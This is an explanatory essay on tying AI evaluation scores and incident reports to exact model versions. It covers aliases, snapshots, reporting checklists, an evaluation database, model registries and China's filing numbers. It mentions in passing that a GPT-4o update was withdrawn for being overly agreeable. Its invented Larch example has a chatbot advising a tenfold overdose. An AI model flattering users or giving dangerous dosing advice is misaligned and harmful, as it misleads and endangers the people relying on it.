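# Tying AI evaluation results and incident reports to exact model versions

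## What a model version is, and how evaluations and incident reports name it

A model version is one particular state of an AI model, distinct from the earlier and later states that its developer offers under the same name. Developers revise their models often, sometimes every few weeks, and frequently keep the same name. Two kinds of public record depend on knowing which version was in use. An evaluation record is a published result, such as a score on a medical or mathematical test, with details of what the testers examined and how. An incident report describes a harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Attribution means establishing which model version a result or incident belongs to. This takes some work because there are several layers between the name a person sees on a screen and the numbers that produce the answer.

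### The layers between a product name and a set of weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its architecture is the plan of calculations that uses them. Together they determine what the model computes. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic, regulatory and standards documents and collected 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of an AI model. They propose defining a model as its weights and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

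ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and also a product. It combines a model with standing instructions, filters, a chat window and tools such as web search, and its developer, OpenAI, can change any of these without changing the model. A May 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes improved instructions for GPT-4o, intended to make it use the image-generation tool more reliably. The entry mentions no new model, and people who chose "GPT-4o" from the menu saw the same name before and after the change.

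GPT-4o is the name of a family, which can hold several versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, is also a family. In early 2025 Anthropic listed two versions of it, dated 20 June 2024 and 22 October 2024. Each was a snapshot, which is a version that the provider offers under its own fixed name, and each name ended in the version's date. Anthropic also offered an alias, `claude-3-5-sonnet-latest`. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` from an October 2025 snapshot to a December one on 13 January 2026. A program that requested `gpt-realtime-mini` the day before and the day after would have reached two different models with no change to its code.

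A model name's form doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the mix-up as a common misconception. OpenAI's documentation page for a 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a single snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Google sorts its names into stable, preview, latest and experimental, and promises only that stable models "usually" do not change.

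Users reach a snapshot through the systems that run it. An endpoint is the network address through which a provider answers requests, and one snapshot can sit behind several. Customers could reach the Claude models through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, for example. The serving configuration is the software, hardware, numerical precision and default settings with which the provider runs the model. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each identifier but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing the weights. In September 2026 it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, three days after releasing them, and kept both names. OpenAI sensibly advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, because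 scores from before and after the fix would carry the same identifier.

### Twenty-two identifiers from one study

*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025) shows how these names look in practice. The researchers gave language models 60 common cases and 104 complex ones, releasing the clinical details in stages, as a doctor would receive them. They used a Python program to send the cases through the providers' APIs, the interfaces by which one program calls another, so they tested the models without the consumer products around them. They listed an identifier for every model because companies update their models frequently and eventually withdraw old ones. The 22 entries fall into five groups.

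| Kind of entry, with an example | Entries | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Dated snapshot: `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 10 | The weights | Settings and serving configuration |
| Dated snapshot plus a setting: `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219_thinking` | 5 | The weights and one setting | Other settings and serving configuration |
| Numbered version: `gemini-1.5-pro-002` | 4 | One numbered release | Settings and serving configuration |
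| Dated experimental version: `gemini-2.0-pro-exp-02-05` | 2 | One release, for as long as Google keeps it | Settings, serving configuration and how long the release lasts |
| Alias: `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 1 | The family, and its link to ChatGPT | The weights, and everything above them |

The plain dated entries give most of the information a reader could ask for. The date in `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, for example, shows which of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the researchers used. Anthropic stated at the time that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform, so the choice of endpoint does not affect which weights they used.

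One Claude snapshot, `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219`, appears in two rows, once under that name and once with "_thinking" added. Both rows use the same weights, but the second turns on extended thinking, an option that makes the model reason at length before it answers. The suffix looks like the researchers' own label, since Anthropic's list of names from that period has no such identifier. Two OpenAI snapshots, of o1 and o3-mini, also appear twice, at "high" and "medium" reasoning effort, another setting the customer chooses. The 22 rows therefore contain 19 distinct provider names. A setting can change a score, though the change here was small. When Dinc and colleagues asked for a ranked list of diagnoses on 40 common cases, with laboratory results included, the plain Claude entry put the right answer first in all 40 cases and the thinking entry did so in 38 (95%).

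The experimental Gemini entries need a little more caution because Google warned in 2025 that it could replace one experimental model with another without notice. However, Google also offered a shorter name, ending in "-exp" with no date, that always pointed to the newest version. This suggests that each dated name referred to a single version while it was available.

`chatgpt-4o-latest` is the entry that cannot be traced to a set of weights. OpenAI described it as pointing to whichever GPT-4o snapshot ChatGPT was using. The study's methods section gives no test dates, but the newest Claude snapshot in the table dates from 19 February 2025 and the paper came out on 12 June. Between those dates, OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March and 25 April, then withdrew the April update on 29 April because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI confirms that it released the March version under the alias.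 If the alias followed ChatGPT throughout and the tests took place in that period, the score of at least 96.7% on the common cases with basic test results could have come from any of three versions of GPT-4o. Checking this later is difficult because OpenAI announced that it would shut down the alias on 17 February 2026.

Even a good table covers only the models listed in it. The paper's results include a figure for "Claude 3.7 Opus", a model that appears neither in the study's table nor in Anthropic's list from the time. The name is probably a slip for Claude 3 Opus, but readers have to guess. A language model also did most of the grading, with human doctors checking 390 of its judgements, but the methods section does not name that model.

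### How an evaluation record comes about

In most evaluations, someone picks a model, reaches it through a provider's endpoint or runs the weights on their own machines, and uses a harness, a program that sends the test questions and scores the answers. Researchers publish the results in papers, as Dinc and colleagues did, while leaderboards continually rank many models. Developers also publish results for their own models, usually at release. OpenAI's June 2025 note on o3-pro compares it with o1-pro and with o3 at medium effort, but its text doesn't give a snapshot for any of the three.

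Aliases are a particular problem for leaderboards because a row can stay up after the model behind it has changed. LM Arena, which ranks models by human preference, addressed this by adding its own date to `chatgpt-4o-latest` when the March 2025 version arrived. The software developer Simon Willison reported the new ranking that day and, in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025), called the alias risky to build on because it tends to change without warning.

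*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared database, the largest attempt to bring these scattered records together. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 reporting formats. Its records distinguish results from the developer, an independent party and the contributors themselves, since incentives and reliability can differ. They can also include the harness settings, which can change a score. In an older case, published scores for LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU included both 63.7 and 48.8 because they were produced with different harnesses.

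Every format in the collection includes a model name, but that name may not identify a version. The database records each model as a developer and a name, so an entry can be only as exact as the name its source supplied. The platform the evaluator used to access the model is unknown or absent in 98% of rows.

### How an incident record comes about

An incident record usually starts with a news story, such as a report that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, or with a lawsuit. The journalist or lawyer knows only the product and perhaps the model family. Someone then submits the story to a database, and an editor decides whether it counts as an incident and, if so, whether it needs a new entry or belongs under an existing one.

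The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Its director, McGregor (2026), writes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that anyone can submit a report, humans review the reports, and humans and machines share the work of classifying them. In practice, a few people do much of the submitting. The database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents.

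Two other collections draw on similar material. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository indexes public reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor finds events in the international press using a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

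Public sources seldom identify the exact weights involved in an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the weights and the configuration of the wider system as examples of facts that may be unavailable to the person filing the report. Some incidents also last for months or years, and the developer may replace the model more than once in that time, so one entry may cover several versions.

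In another kind of incident report, the developer or the company that deployed the system reports to a public authority, as the European Union's AI Act provides for "serious" incidents. A developer is far better placed than a journalist to identify which version was running, but Paeth and colleagues caution that even developers cannot always do so, because customers alter the systems they buy and logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed.

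### Registries, and the disagreement over a remedy

A registry is a maintained list whose keeper gives each entry a unique code, called a registry identifier, that other people can cite and look up. In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program has for years given each known software flaw a standard identifier so that researchers, companies and governments can be sure they mean the same flaw. The AI Incident Database followed its example by numbering incidents; Incident 6 is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which allegedly posted racist messages on Twitter. Batzner and colleagues likewise give each evaluation run a code, but their database identifies the model by the developer's name for it. A model registry would give the model a code too, so an evaluation and an incident report that cited the same code could be matched.

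People disagree about whether that is the right remedy. Some think testers should report more details, starting with the snapshot, the settings and the date. Others think free-text names will never match reliably, so every evaluation and incident report should carry an identifier from a registry. Still others think records should describe the whole system, not just the model, because instructions, tools and filters also shape what users experience. The choice depends on how often evaluations already name the version, what incident reports record about the model, how much is lost when the version is missing, and whether the model running under a name is the one that was registered or tested.

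## The case for fuller reporting by the people who test models

Anyone who tests a model has to select it first, by typing an identifier into a program, choosing a name from a menu or downloading a file. If testers have the identifier, the settings and the date, attribution fails mainly because they don't publish these details. A standard list of what to include would fix this. Dinc and colleagues came close to full reporting with one table of 22 entries.

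A reporting standard needs no new authority. In September 2024, Park, Suh and colleagues published a checklist for medical studies, *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, in the Korean Journal of Radiology, and announced that the journal would ask authors, reviewers or both to use it. Park is the journal's editor-in-chief, so the journal could do this without a law or help from the companies whose models the studies test.

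Reporting by testers also works for models whose developers would never cooperate with an outside body. A researcher in Seoul can write down which Chinese open-weight model she downloaded, what she changed and when she ran it, whether or not the developer keeps a public list. Once a provider has withdrawn a model, the tester's record may be the best remaining evidence of what it was.

People who combine results from many studies depend on those studies to report exact model versions. When a critic raised changing versions as a problem for a review of language models in mental health, the reviewers answered in *Authors' Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026) that they had grouped the models as closely as the original studies allowed. Their appendix gives snapshot-level identifiers for several studies, but where a study gave only a family name, the reviewers had little information about which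 version was tested.

### What the guidelines require about the model

Park and colleagues wrote the original six-item MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist mainly for studies in which researchers typed questions into a chatbot. Its first item covers the model's name, version and manufacturer, the date of the queries, the cutoff date of the training data and whether the model had access to the web. As more researchers began to use APIs or run models themselves, Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) extended the checklist in an update under the same title. Authors should now give the minor version where possible and state whether they used a chatbot, an API or their own machines. If they ran an open model themselves, they should give the source of the weights, any changes they made, and the commit hash or release tag if there is one. A commit hash identifies one exact state of the files in a repository, so it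 can identify a set of weights much more reliably than a product name.

The training data's cutoff date is of limited use for attributing results to a model, because different models can share the same date. One study that the 2025 update quotes as an example gives October 2023 as the cutoff for both GPT-4o and o1.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers biomedical research more broadly. Its checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. One subitem that applies to every study covers the model's name, version and last date of training. To work out which version an alias pointed to, though, a reader needs the date of the test rather than the date of training.

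The most exacting rules come from software engineering. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, separate what authors must report from what they should report. In the paper itself, authors must give:

- the exact version of the model or tool
- every setting they configured that affects the output
- the date on which they ran the study.

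Testers should also report any checksum or fingerprint, and the settings they left at their defaults, since a provider can change a default later. If they used a quantised model, which is stored at lower numerical precision to save memory, they should give the level and method of quantisation.

Baltes and colleagues provide a sample statement for researchers to copy. It identifies the model as `gpt-4`, version 0125-Preview, accessed through Microsoft's Azure service on 10 January 2025. It also lists the temperature (which controls how random the answers are, here 0.7), three other settings, and the system fingerprint `fp_6b68a8204b`, a code from OpenAI that describes the configuration of its servers. If the fingerprint changes during a study, the researchers know that something behind the endpoint has changed, but nobody outside OpenAI can use the code to return to the earlier configuration.

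For a model that researchers run themselves, a checksum lets a reader check that they have the same file, because software calculates it from the file's contents. The guidelines' example is Llama 3.3 with the tag `70b-instruct-q8_0` and the checksum `d5b5e1b84868`. A reader with suitable hardware can start that model with one command.

When a study uses models in several roles, Baltes and colleagues expect authors to declare each one separately. Under that rule, Dinc and colleagues would have had to name the model that graded most of their answers.

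Nobody enforces any of this strictly. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing version as a minor correction and rarely as grounds for rejection. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, found that only 27.6% of radiology studies reported the exact model version, with no improvement in the five months after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist first appeared online. Five months is a short test of the checklist, because many of those papers were probably finished before their authors could have seen it.

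### How Every Eval Ever stores a result

Checklists can improve future papers, but they leave the details in prose and tables that computers cannot easily compare. Every Eval Ever, the shared database described in the previous section, uses the same format, or schema, for every result. Each record covers one evaluation run of one model, and Batzner and colleagues divide it into five blocks.

1. The source block names the organisation behind the result and its relationship to the model's developer. It also shows whether the contributor copied the result from a paper or leaderboard or took it from an evaluation run.
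2. The model block holds an identifier in the form developer/name, such as `openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. If the tester used a remote API, it can also give the inference platform, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the tester ran the model locally, it can give the inference engine, which is the software that runs the weights, and that software's version.
3. The configuration block holds settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. When a contributor doesn't know a setting, the record marks it as absent and does not assume the default.
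4. The results block has one entry for each metric, including whether a high or a low number is better. If another model graded the answers, the entry can name that model too.
5. The last block is optional. It links to a separate file with the individual questions, answers and scores.

The harness and its version have a field of their own. One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* contains these entries, among others:

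| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Organisation that ran the test | Arcadia Impact |
| Relationship to the model's developer | Third party |
| Harness | `inspect_ai`, version 0.3.87 |
| Model | `grok-2-1212` |
| Benchmark | GAIA, a test for tool-using agents |
| Accuracy | 0.038 |

A reader can see that an outside organisation, not Grok's developer xAI, ran the test, and can tell which release of the harness it used. Only the digits at the end of the model's name, which look like a date (12 December), distinguish this version from others called Grok 2. The database's automatic checks cover required fields, data types and consistency, so a record that named the model only as `grok-2` could also pass.

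### Why the database accepts gaps and gives each run its own code

Batzner and colleagues deliberately kept the list of required fields short. More than 160,000 of their runs came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Most of the database therefore describes finished work, and the person adding a record usually can't supply what the original authors left out. A strict standard would have excluded much of this material. The researchers conservatively estimate that rerunning everything would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and models that their providers have withdrawn can't be rerun at all.

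Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, made the same choice for a reporting tool that draws on the database. They had reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who use the results. They believe that requiring unpublished details would recreate the barriers that kept people from adopting earlier reporting tools.

The database also gives each run a random code. Batzner and colleagues decided against identifying runs by model, benchmark, harness and settings because no fixed set of details reliably identifies a run. Two runs with the same recorded details can differ because the model's output is partly random or because the contributor left out a setting that mattered. Serving software can also make a difference, as the researchers found when they reran published results from HELM, a widely used harness. If the details served as the identifier, a second,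 conflicting result could be mistaken for a duplicate and disappear, whereas separate codes keep both results visible.

For example, the database keeps both conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B. If a third contributor submitted another score without naming the harness, the database would issue a warning, accept the record and mark the harness as missing. Anyone whose analysis depended on the harness could then filter that record out.

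Under this design, whoever analyses the data has to spot duplicates. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a 2026 collection of comments on the schema, one contributor regrets that there is no good readable way to identify runs with "slightly different params". Another worries that submitting the same record twice could create redundant copies, since each would carry a new creation date.

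Once the database has accepted a record, nobody edits it, because other people's analyses may already refer to it. To correct a model identifier, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a short reason. These rules suit attribution well because, if testers later discover which snapshot they used, readers can see both the original name and the correction. Batzner and colleagues present the procedure as a proposal, since nobody had yet disputed a record when they wrote it.

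### One name for several versions, and several names for one

The model identifier is the weakest part of the schema for attribution because it is only a naming convention. Under the contributors' guide, the identifier should be the model's name on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, or else the exact name used in the provider's API. The guide's examples include a dated name, `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219`, and an undated one, `gemini-2.5-pro`. If a provider changes a model but keeps its name, contributors can follow the guide and still give two versions the same identifier.

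A database can also split results for one model name across two spellings. Batzner and colleagues' table of the most-tested models lists "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, separately from "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. The names differ only in their hyphens, and either row could contain results from both the June and October 2024 snapshots.

Reuel and colleagues built a software layer that maps different spellings of a model's name to a stable identifier. Their example is a model that appears in different sources as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` and "OpenAI GPT-4". Only `gpt-4-0613` names a specific snapshot, so putting all three under one identifier would lose the exact version.

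### When the tester doesn't know the version

The most serious objection to relying on authors is that an author who requested a model by an alias may not know which version they tested, in which case a checklist won't help.

Testers sometimes have the exact model version in their logs but don't report it. Some evaluation logs record the name of the model that answered as well as the name the tester requested. Batzner and colleagues wrote a converter for logs from Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, that uses the name of the model that answered when it is available. It can turn `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` into `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. This supports the idea that better habits would solve part of the problem.

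Test dates can also help identify a model version. In their 2025 update, Park and colleagues quote a study that used GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude between 29 April and 15 May 2024. They also list three snapshots of GPT-4o, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. If the study used one of these, it must have been the first, because the other two did not exist yet. The dates are much less useful for identifying the version of "Claude", since a provider can offer several models under one brand at the same time. For `chatgpt-4o-latest` in Dinc and colleagues' table, test dates might have narrowed three possible versions to one.

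Unfortunately, Every Eval Ever makes the test date optional. Its schema requires only the date the record was created, which may be months or years after the test. One maintainer explains in the review that results copied from other sources often lack a test date. The converters recover dates from harness logs, so the gap mainly affects results that contributors copy from papers and leaderboards.

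The exact version is harder to identify when testing a chatbot. Park and colleagues warn that an interface offering "gpt-4o" may be running any of the three snapshots without notice. They still want authors to give the test date, but if the provider publishes no record of its changes, a date can only narrow the possibilities.

### What a blank can tell a reader

Defenders of fuller reporting can reply that it helps readers to be told when a version is unknown. If a record gives an alias and a test date and states that the tester did not know the version, readers know not to treat the score as a result for a particular snapshot. They can leave it out of an analysis that needs exact versions and still use it in a rougher comparison of model families. Baltes and colleagues likewise recommend that authors studying commercial products report what they can see and acknowledge the limits.

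The reply is convincing for settings such as temperature, where the database plainly shows that a value is missing. It is less convincing for the version. The schema requires a model identifier but has no separate version field, so an entry such as `openai/gpt-4o` looks complete. A reader can't tell from that entry alone whether the tester didn't know the snapshot, knew it and left it out, or believed the name was already exact. A contributor can explain this in a free-text field for additional details, but the schema does not require it.

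A separate version field would fix much of this with little effort, provided it distinguished "the tester did not know" from "the source did not report it". According to notes from July 2026, the maintainers have not settled how to record missing values in general, including whether "unknown" is the right entry for every kind of field. REFINE, another reporting checklist, is more informative. Authors mark each item as fully reported, partly reported, not reported or not applicable. If they can't find a model's official release date, they give the date they used the model and cite its documentation or the relevant version of the provider's changelog, so later readers know where to look.

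## The case for a registry identifier in every evaluation and incident report

Evaluators and people reporting incidents are right to write "version unknown" when they can't identify the version, but that doesn't help their readers. The developer usually knows the version, because someone at the company decided to release new weights under the model's name and knows when that happened. With a model registry, the developer would record each release once and receive a code for it, which others could copy into their reports instead of working out the version themselves.

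The main proposals for model registries focus more on regulation than on record-keeping. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that governments needed basic information about powerful models before they could decide what to do about them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a full design. Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on law and technology, co-wrote both.

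### Registration before release, with checks by buyers

The 2023 proposal would require developers to register generative models starting slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large a model was, how they had trained it and what they knew about its capabilities, but they would not hand over the weights or training data. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model that required registration. Hadfield and colleagues suggested that a secure office in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first.

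McKernon and colleagues suggest example thresholds for registration. A developer would register a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations), its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens (short pieces of text), or it used at least 10¹² parameters at a time. For models that specialise in dangerous areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, 10²³ operations would be enough.

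An entry would include the developer's legal name and contact details, the trade name of the model family, a unique name for each version submitted, the release date, and the version's status, such as on the market or recalled. These fields matter most for attribution. The developer would also describe the model's size, training, security and intended uses, and report the results of any evaluations it had run. It wouldn't have to run a particular test or wait for approval.

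Developers would register a model before giving the public direct or API access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered asking for registration during development, but information from that stage would be less reliable, and developers never release many of the models they work on.

Customers would do much of the enforcement. A business that wanted to use a model above the thresholds would first have to check that the developer had registered it. Businesses that skipped this check and developers that failed to register could face fines. To allow such checks, a small part of the registry would be public, and the rest would stay confidential. Anyone could search the public part for a model, and each registered model would have a unique identifier. Developers could also show a certificate or stamp in their products, like the padlock that a browser displays for a secure website.

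Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that a buyer's software might check a model's registration at each API call. If officials discovered a serious risk, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. She calls this an off-switch. The check would also help with attribution, because the software could save the model's identifier each time.

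### How the code would reach a paper or an incident report

McKernon and colleagues mention attribution only briefly, in a list of things a registry could make possible. They suggest connecting the registry to a mandatory incident database so that officials could match incidents to models. They also cite medical devices as a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of device identifiers covering product names, models and versions, and collects reports of patients harmed by devices.

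For language models, the same idea would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer registers a version before releasing it, and the registry issues a code.
2. The provider returns the code with every response, next to the model name that its API already sends back.
3. The evaluator's harness saves the code in its log. Companies that build products on the model save it too, and display it where users can find it.
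4. The evaluator copies the code into the published result. Someone reporting an incident copies it from the product, or asks the company to look it up in the log for that day.
5. Anyone who enters the code in a search page finds every result and incident that cites it.

Parts of this system already exist. OpenAI has returned a fingerprint of its server configuration with responses, some evaluation harnesses log the name of the model that answered, and the European Union's form for reporting serious incidents has a field for a database registration number. Open-weight models need a slightly different method because people run them without a provider. The developer could include the identifier in the download files, and the registry could store a checksum so that anyone could confirm that the weights match the identifier.

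This arrangement would require very little of people who report or reuse results. A journalist could copy a code without knowing what a snapshot is. Researchers who combined results from several databases wouldn't have to guess whether "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" meant the same model. Someone who requested an alias would still get the code of the version that answered.

Evaluators could leave out a registry code as easily as they leave out a snapshot name. But if Every Eval Ever required a code, its software could look the code up and reject any record whose code didn't exist, which it can't do with a free-text name such as `grok-2`.

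### An invented case: version 2 passes and version 3 fails

In this invented example, a company sells a model called Larch. In March it releases version 2, and the registry issues the code R-5521. A university laboratory gives the model 500 questions about medicine doses, and it answers 96% correctly. In June the company releases version 3 under the same public name, with the code R-6038. In July a pharmacy's chatbot running on Larch tells a customer to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller.

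Without the codes, a reader would find a paper reporting that Larch scored 96% on doses and a news story saying it recommended an overdose. The reader might conclude that the laboratory's test was poor, or that the customer had asked one of the 4% of questions the model gets wrong. A hospital using version 2 might switch it off.

With the codes, the pharmacy finds R-6038 in its log and includes it in the incident report. A search for both codes would then show this:

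| Code | Version | Evaluations | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-5521 | Larch 2, released in March | Dose test, 96% correct | None reported |
| R-6038 | Larch 3, released in June | None | Overdose advice, July |

The laboratory never tested version 3, which gave the bad advice, so its 96% score doesn't show that version 3 is reliable and isn't contradicted by the incident. The next step is to run the same 500 questions on version 3. If the score drops to 80%, the update is a likely cause. If it is still 96%, investigators should look more closely at how the pharmacy set up its chatbot. The codes don't explain the failure, but they stop people from treating a result for one version as evidence about the other.

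### How software security records affected versions

Unlike the codes in the Larch case, a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier belongs to a security flaw rather than to the software. The record under that identifier lists the products and versions that have the flaw.

MITRE's *CVE Assignment Information Format*, an older official guide, illustrates this with a vulnerability in software from a made-up company, BigCompanySoft. An attacker can use a specially prepared image to run code on a customer's computer. The version field reads "All versions prior to version 2.5", so a customer with version 2.4 knows to update.

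The CVE Program's current format lets software read which versions a vulnerability affects. The record's writer marks a version or range of versions as affected, unaffected or unknown. The status can change partway through a range, for instance when a fix is released. If the writer gives no status for a version and sets no default, the version counts as unknown rather than unaffected.

AI incident databases could borrow this directly. The Larch record would list version 3 as affected and version 2 as unknown until someone tested version 2 with the customer's question. Many incident reports lack the details that such a list requires. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of self-driving car accidents often contain no technical details to distinguish one from another, so investigators group them together.

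Identifying the affected versions is harder with AI models. "Prior to version 2.5" makes sense because the company numbers its releases in order. But OpenAI has offered GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini at the same time, and those names don't show whether a fault in one is likely to affect another. A registry could help by recording which earlier version each new one came from.

People who write CVE records can also identify the version more easily than people who report AI incidents. In MITRE's example, BigCompanySoft assigns the identifier for a flaw in its own product, whereas the first report of an AI incident usually comes from an outsider. A software flaw can often be reproduced on demand, but a language model might give a dangerous answer once in fifty attempts, so an investigator would need many trials before marking a version as unaffected.

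### China's filing numbers identify a family or a service

China's system is the closest to what registry supporters want. Companies must file many public-facing AI services with the authorities, who issue them numbers they are supposed to display. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes this system as a form of approval before release, since companies that don't meet the requirements may be unable to launch their products.

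The Guangzhou government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two kinds of number for generative AI. A company that files a large model receives a filing number after provincial and national officials review its documents and test the model. A company whose public service calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration and receives a launch number.

The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that companies had filed 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and that applications already on the market had to show the name of the model and its filing number, or their own launch number. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts another 48 newly filed services and 46 newly registered applications for January and February 2026.

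People have begun to copy filing numbers into other records, as the registry proposals would require. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering large-model projects on campus, requires staff who have fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further for their own purpose) to name the original model and state whether it is on file. If it is, they must also state who filed it, when, and under what number.

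However, a filing number doesn't identify a model version. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 filings, updated to November 2025, and found that they track general model families. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are different models but share a single entry, "DeepSeek". The many models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025 appear as three entries: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

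The rules do address changes. Pi and colleagues report that companies must update their filings within 10 to 20 working days. But Qian found that only a few developers refiled after updating their models, in 2022 and 2023. If a chatbot built on DeepSeek gave dangerous advice today, its launch number would identify the chatbot and the filing number would identify the DeepSeek family, but investigators would still have to ask the company which model was running.

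China's experience therefore supports half of the case for an identifier. A government can get companies to obtain and display numbers, and other institutions will copy those numbers. But a number is only as precise as the entry behind it, and a duty to update entries accomplishes little if most developers never refile.

### Registries in other countries

Elsewhere, most registers cover the algorithms that public bodies use. Pi and colleagues compare China's system with the UK's, which is compulsory across central government. UK departments publish a description of each tool and update it after a substantial change, though they face no penalty if they don't. Canada announced its first federal AI register in November 2025, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and several American cities also have registers. A citizen can use such a register to find out that a department uses a chatbot, but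 it isn't designed to give a commercial model a code that testers everywhere could cite.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to register high-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, so its register is organised around systems and their uses.

Hadfield, writing in 2026, found no AI-specific registration regime in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results, but the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025. Even while the order was in force, those reports went to the government and gave the public nothing to cite. Government testing before release would have the same problem. Officials may record exactly which version they tested, but people outside the government can't use that record to attribute a result or an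 incident unless officials also publish a code for the version.

### Why the proposed registry may be too coarse

McKernon and colleagues didn't want developers to have to file a full entry for every minor revision. Their example is GPT-3, which was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. The FDA faces a similar problem with medicines and lets a company register several strengths of the same drug together.

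They therefore allow developers to group versions into families. A developer would file a complete entry only for a version that clearly surpassed the rest of its family, for example by 20% in size, training computation, amount of training data or a dangerous capability. For any other version, the developer would need to report only the name. A version released more than two years after the first registration would have to go into a new family. Twice a year, developers would correct their entries or confirm that they were still accurate.

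These rules suit a government that wants to track the most powerful models, but they are much less useful for attribution, because confusion often comes from small changes made under an unchanged name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update after four days. A developer can change a model's manner like that without making it 20% larger, so under these rules it might only have to report a name, and the recommendation sets no separate deadline for doing so. If the developer waited for the next twice-yearly registry update, the version could be gone for months before it appeared there.

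It is also unclear what the public code would identify. McKernon and colleagues want a unique name for each version and a unique identifier for each registered model, but they don't settle whether a minor version gets its own identifier. If it doesn't, and Larch 3 is only slightly larger than Larch 2, both would carry the code R-5521. A search would then show the 96% score and the overdose together, as if they belonged to the same model. That could be worse than having no code, because people expect a registry number to be exact.

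Grouping versions by family would also make the registry less useful for its main purpose. If a buyer's software checked the code for Larch 3, it would confirm that the family was registered, but the detailed disclosures might describe version 2. To stop people using version 3, officials would have to suspend the whole family, including a version that was working well.

McKernon and colleagues expect companies to put as many models as possible into one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, they would hold the entire family to the strictest rule that any member triggers. In China, some incentives work in the opposite direction, because local governments pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui District offers up to 5 million yuan (about $715,000), according to Qian, who warns that some filings may simply reflect the subsidies. Neither arrangement gives companies much reason to create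 a separate entry when a model's weights change.

### What finer registration would cost

A simple solution is to give every version a code without requiring a full disclosure for each one. The family would have one main code, and each released set of weights would have a suffix. Larch 2 would become R-5521.2 and Larch 3, R-5521.3. The developer would still file a complete entry only for a major advance. For each new suffix, it would add only the version's name, its release date, the version it came from and a checksum of the weights. For a family the size of GPT-3's, that would mean a handful of long entries and several dozen very short ones.

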